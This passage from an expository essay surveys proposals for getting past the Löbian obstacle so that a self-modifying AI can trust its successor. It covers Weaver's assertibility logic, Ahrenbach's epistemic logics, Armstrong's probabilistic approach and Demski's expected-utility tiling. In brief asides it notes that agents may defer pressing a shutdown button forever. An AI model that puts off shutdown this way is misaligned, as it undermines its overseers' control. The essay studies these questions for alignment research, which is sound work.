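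Deleting every "it is provable that" from the machine's theorems also fails. Peano Arithmetic proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1. After the deletion, this becomes "if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

Weaver therefore adds a predicate for assertibility to the language, written here as J. Jφ means that φ has a perfect rational justification. The logic is intuitionistic. J distributes over implication, as □ does, and J(φ and ψ) is equivalent to Jφ and Jψ, with the same holding for "or" and "for all". Weaver includes φ → Jφ, which he calls capture, but leaves out the converse, Jφ → φ, which he calls release. Accepting release would mean endorsing every justification, including those that rely on release.

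The theory must omit release to stay consistent. Let M be a sentence equivalent to ¬JM, "this sentence is not assertible". If M holds, JM follows by capture and ¬JM follows from the equivalence, so the theory refutes M. With release, JM would imply M, which implies ¬JM, so the theory would also prove ¬JM. Since ¬JM is equivalent to M, the theory would then prove both M and its negation.

A further axiom makes each of the theory's main axioms assertible. The theory, here called T_J, can then reason about its own proofs:

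1. Every axiom of T_J is assertible. For the main axioms, the further axiom states this, and capture gives it for the further axiom itself.
2. If the premises of an inference are assertible, so is the conclusion, because J distributes over implication.
3. By induction on the lines of a proof, everything T_J proves is assertible.

T_J proves □φ → Jφ for all of its own sentences at once. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, which concerns □φ → φ. Weaver then changes the rule for acting so that whenever φ licenses an action, Jφ does too. The assistant's report is now enough, and so is "φ or □φ", because Jφ follows from φ by capture and from □φ by □φ → Jφ.

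An agent that approves a successor has to endorse in advance every judgment the successor might act on, which Weaver grants is much harder than relying on an assistant that only proves things. His solution adds infinitely many constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. The first agent may act if it proves that its action makes the goal G assertible to degree κ₁, which means G with κ₁ copies of J in front. Its successor needs only degree κ₂, so when the successor acts, a proof exists that its action makes G assertible to degree κ₂. The theorem about proofs puts one more J in front, which raises the degree to κ₂ + 1 = κ₁. The first agent can therefore approve the successor, and all the agents use the same theory.

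No ordinary numbers satisfy all of these equations, since they would have to decrease forever. The equations are consistent because any single proof uses only finitely many of them. Weaver calls the solution nonstandard and suspects that the problem, as posed, has no standard one. His guarantee that the agents prove no false theorems assumes a base theory whose axioms are true of the ordinary numbers. The axioms for κ₁, κ₂, … are not true of the ordinary numbers, and Weaver assumes a version of the guarantee for them without proving it.

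The agents with the button seem to have a problem under this rule too. If tomorrow's agent doesn't press it, that agent has a proof that a later press is assertible to degree κ₂, and today's agent can turn that into assertibility to degree κ₁. Every agent may therefore wait for a later one to press the button.

### Weaker axioms for knowledge

Philosophers and game theorists often describe an agent's knowledge with a modal logic in which Kφ means that the agent knows φ. Most such logics include the truth axiom Kφ → φ, which has the same form as the soundness schema. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) points out that the popular ones also satisfy the conditions for Löb's theorem once the agent can consider self-referential sentences. The theorem and the truth axiom would then together imply that the agent knows every sentence.

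Ahrenbach keeps the truth axiom and drops positive introspection, Kφ → KKφ, which corresponds to D3. Ahrenbach must also drop negative introspection, by which an agent that doesn't know φ knows that it doesn't, because together with the truth axiom it implies positive introspection. Ahrenbach drops both kinds of introspection for belief too. The logic keeps distribution and necessitation, and still requires that beliefs be consistent and that the agent believe whatever it knows. A new axiom allows the agent to believe φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ. A second, weaker logic requires only that an agent that believes φ not know that it fails to know φ.

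Dropping introspection does not remove the contradiction, however. Let N be a sentence equivalent to ¬KN, "the agent does not know this sentence".

1. KN → N (truth axiom)
2. KN → ¬KN (from 1 and the meaning of N)
3. ¬KN (from 2)
4. N (from 3 and the meaning of N)
5. KN (necessitation, from 4)

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. The argument is a form of the knower paradox and uses neither kind of introspection. Ahrenbach uses Kripke models to show that Löb's theorem is not derivable in the new logics. In a model where the truth axiom holds, no formula can be equivalent at every world to the statement that it is not known, so these models contain no sentence like N. The logics are safe only for agents that cannot form such sentences, but Ahrenbach argues that human-like agents can form them.

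Even if we set this aside, A still cannot use the weaker logics to decide whether it may install B. The truth axiom applies to every agent, so A can infer φ from "B knows φ". But A learns from B's code only that B will have a proof in T that a valve setting is safe. That proof counts as knowledge only if the setting is in fact safe, which is what A was trying to establish. If A instead treats the proof as one of B's beliefs, no axiom lets A infer that the belief is true. The weaker logics change what A may conclude from B's knowledge, but they don't establish that B's proofs amount to knowledge.

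### Probabilities instead of proofs

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. He used the probabilistic logic that Christiano and others had developed, in which an agent knows its own probabilities only to within an error that can be arbitrarily small but never zero.

The error breaks the proof of Löb's theorem at D3, the step from □L to □□L. Suppose □ means "has a probability of at least 90%" instead of "provable". If the agent assigns L at least 90%, it can be nearly certain only that it assigns L at least, say, 89.9%. For the earlier steps to work, L has to be equivalent to "if my probability for L is at least 89.9%, then φ". The proof establishes only the slightly weaker statement "if my probability for L is at least 90%, then φ", so L does not follow.

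Löb's theorem is false in this setting. Suppose the agent knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. It proves ¬⊥, so it can prove that it assigns ⊥ a probability below 90%. It therefore proves "if my probability for ⊥ is at least 90%, then ⊥", since it can refute the condition. If Löb's theorem held, the agent would then prove ⊥, which it does not.

Armstrong's result removes a barrier but does not supply an agent that trusts its successor. Yudkowsky made this point about the underlying logic in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), writing that the theory would need a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it before anyone could call the obstacle resolved. Agents that rely on one another's probabilities can also put off pressing the button forever.

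### Agents that maximise expected utility

Demski and colleagues set out to prove the positive result that Armstrong had not given. They drop the premise that an agent must prove its action achieves the goal. Instead, the agent compares expected utilities, which are averages of how good the outcomes would be, weighted by the agent's own probabilities. An agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self when given the chance.

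Many agents fail this test even without a logical obstacle. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. It asks you for $10 on heads, and on tails it pays you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average. After you see heads, paying only loses you $10, so an agent that reconsiders then will refuse, which its earlier self would have wanted to prevent. Demski and colleagues therefore study updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything.

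In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start, with an action for every possible observation. If the environment rewards only outward behaviour, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could have chosen a policy with the same behaviour and no modification. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation, so no decision depends on trusting another. They want to keep the 2013 paper's requirement that a parent be able to trust a child whose choices it cannot predict.

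The other version chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent will choose between a red and a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to choose red the other time, it chooses red now. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself, so the main theorem has to exclude these cases. It makes five assumptions:

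- **Limited self-modification.** A modification fixes exactly one other choice, and it cannot force a further modification.
- **Fairness.** Modifying a choice is worth exactly as much as only appearing to modify it, given that the agent will make that choice anyway.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** Take the best pair of choices, one for now and one for later. The agent expects at least as much from "whatever the best pair has for later" as from naming that choice outright.
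- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the later choice that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it will follow its rule, though it need not know which action the rule will select.

Suppose the agent at the water tank considers on Monday whether to lock Tuesday's setting at 6. By fairness, locking it is worth as much as pretending to lock it when Tuesday's setting will be 6 anyway, which is worth at most as much as the best pair of choices for the two days. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects at least as much as that from acting well on Monday and Tuesday's choice being the one in the best pair. Action coordination and knowledge of the decision procedure imply that Tuesday's agent will make that choice without interference, so locking the setting gains nothing.

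The proof relies mainly on an assumption called faith in joint argmax. In the 2013 model, A needed to infer "this is safe" from "my successor proved this safe". Here the agent simply assumes that whatever its later self judges best will be as good as the best. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They consider the assumption almost a violation of the requirement that the parent not have to predict the child. The proof also needs an agent with coherent expectations about its own expectations. Christiano's framework might supply them, but it is not computable.

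The conclusion is also weaker than the one A wanted, because the expectations come from the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. An agent that badly misjudges the tank can satisfy the theorem and see no reason to modify itself, and the tank can still overflow.

A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to replace the strongest assumption with learning. It first allows the agent's estimate of its later choice to be off by ε. This error does not grow through the proof, so the agent prefers a modification by at most ε. The manuscript then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and bases its estimates on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved. Under further conditions, the average error over all rounds tends to zero.

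One such condition restricts how the agent's choices in different situations may depend on each other. In the manuscript, this condition is unnecessary if the agent keeps exploring, trying every combination of choices infinitely often but ever more rarely. Such exploration is reasonable in a game with small stakes, but at the water tank it would mean opening the valve fully from time to time. An average that tends to zero also allows the agent to make mistakes forever, provided they become rare enough, so it does not give the near-certainty at every rewrite that Fallenstein wanted for an AI that changes its own code.

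The manuscript keeps limited self-modification and assumes that the agent and its modified version share one set of probabilities. It leaves open what happens when a successor learns separately. Demski now studies a related question, according to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS. He models human scientific progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when one should trust the other. In the 2026 essay *Coherent Care*, he was still looking for an achievable next theorem. He also sees a real drawback in updateless decision theory, which needs a prior (the beliefs an agent starts from), and nobody has settled which mathematical truths this prior should contain.

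### Where Löb induction comes in

A proposal that worked because of Löb induction would support the argument that verifiers' safe use of the rule shows that the obstacle is an artifact, but most of these proposals don't use it. Armstrong's agents escape the obstacle because Löb's theorem fails for them, and the proof by Demski and colleagues is a chain of comparisons between expected utilities. Ahrenbach tries to make Löb's theorem underivable. Keeping trust outside the logic adds no rule of inference.

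Weaver is the exception, although he does not mention "later" or program verification. To show that his theory proves nothing false, he defines which sentences count as false at stages 0, 1, 2 and so on. Jφ is never false at stage 0, and it is false at stage n + 1 exactly when φ is false at stage n. The same two clauses define ▷. He also treats implication as the verifiers do, counting "if φ then ψ" as false at a stage if, at that stage or an earlier one, ψ is false and φ is not.

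In this model, assertibility is "later", and Weaver's theorem □φ → Jφ is the delayed soundness schema. His axioms also imply Löb induction for J, by much the same argument as for □ in HA*, because capture is the completeness principle for J.

This connection supports the argument less than it might seem to. Weaver keeps the Gödel coding that, according to the argument, causes the problem, and Löb's theorem still applies to □ in his theory. His own proofs use ordinary induction, on the lines of a proof and on the stages of the model. The machine can act on its assistant's report because Weaver lets it act on Jφ when it cannot prove φ. A theorem from outside the machine's theory justifies this permission. It states that if the base theory is sound, no false sentence of arithmetic becomes provable, even with any finite number of J's in front. For the same reason, verifiers need an adequacy theorem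 to remove their ▷s.
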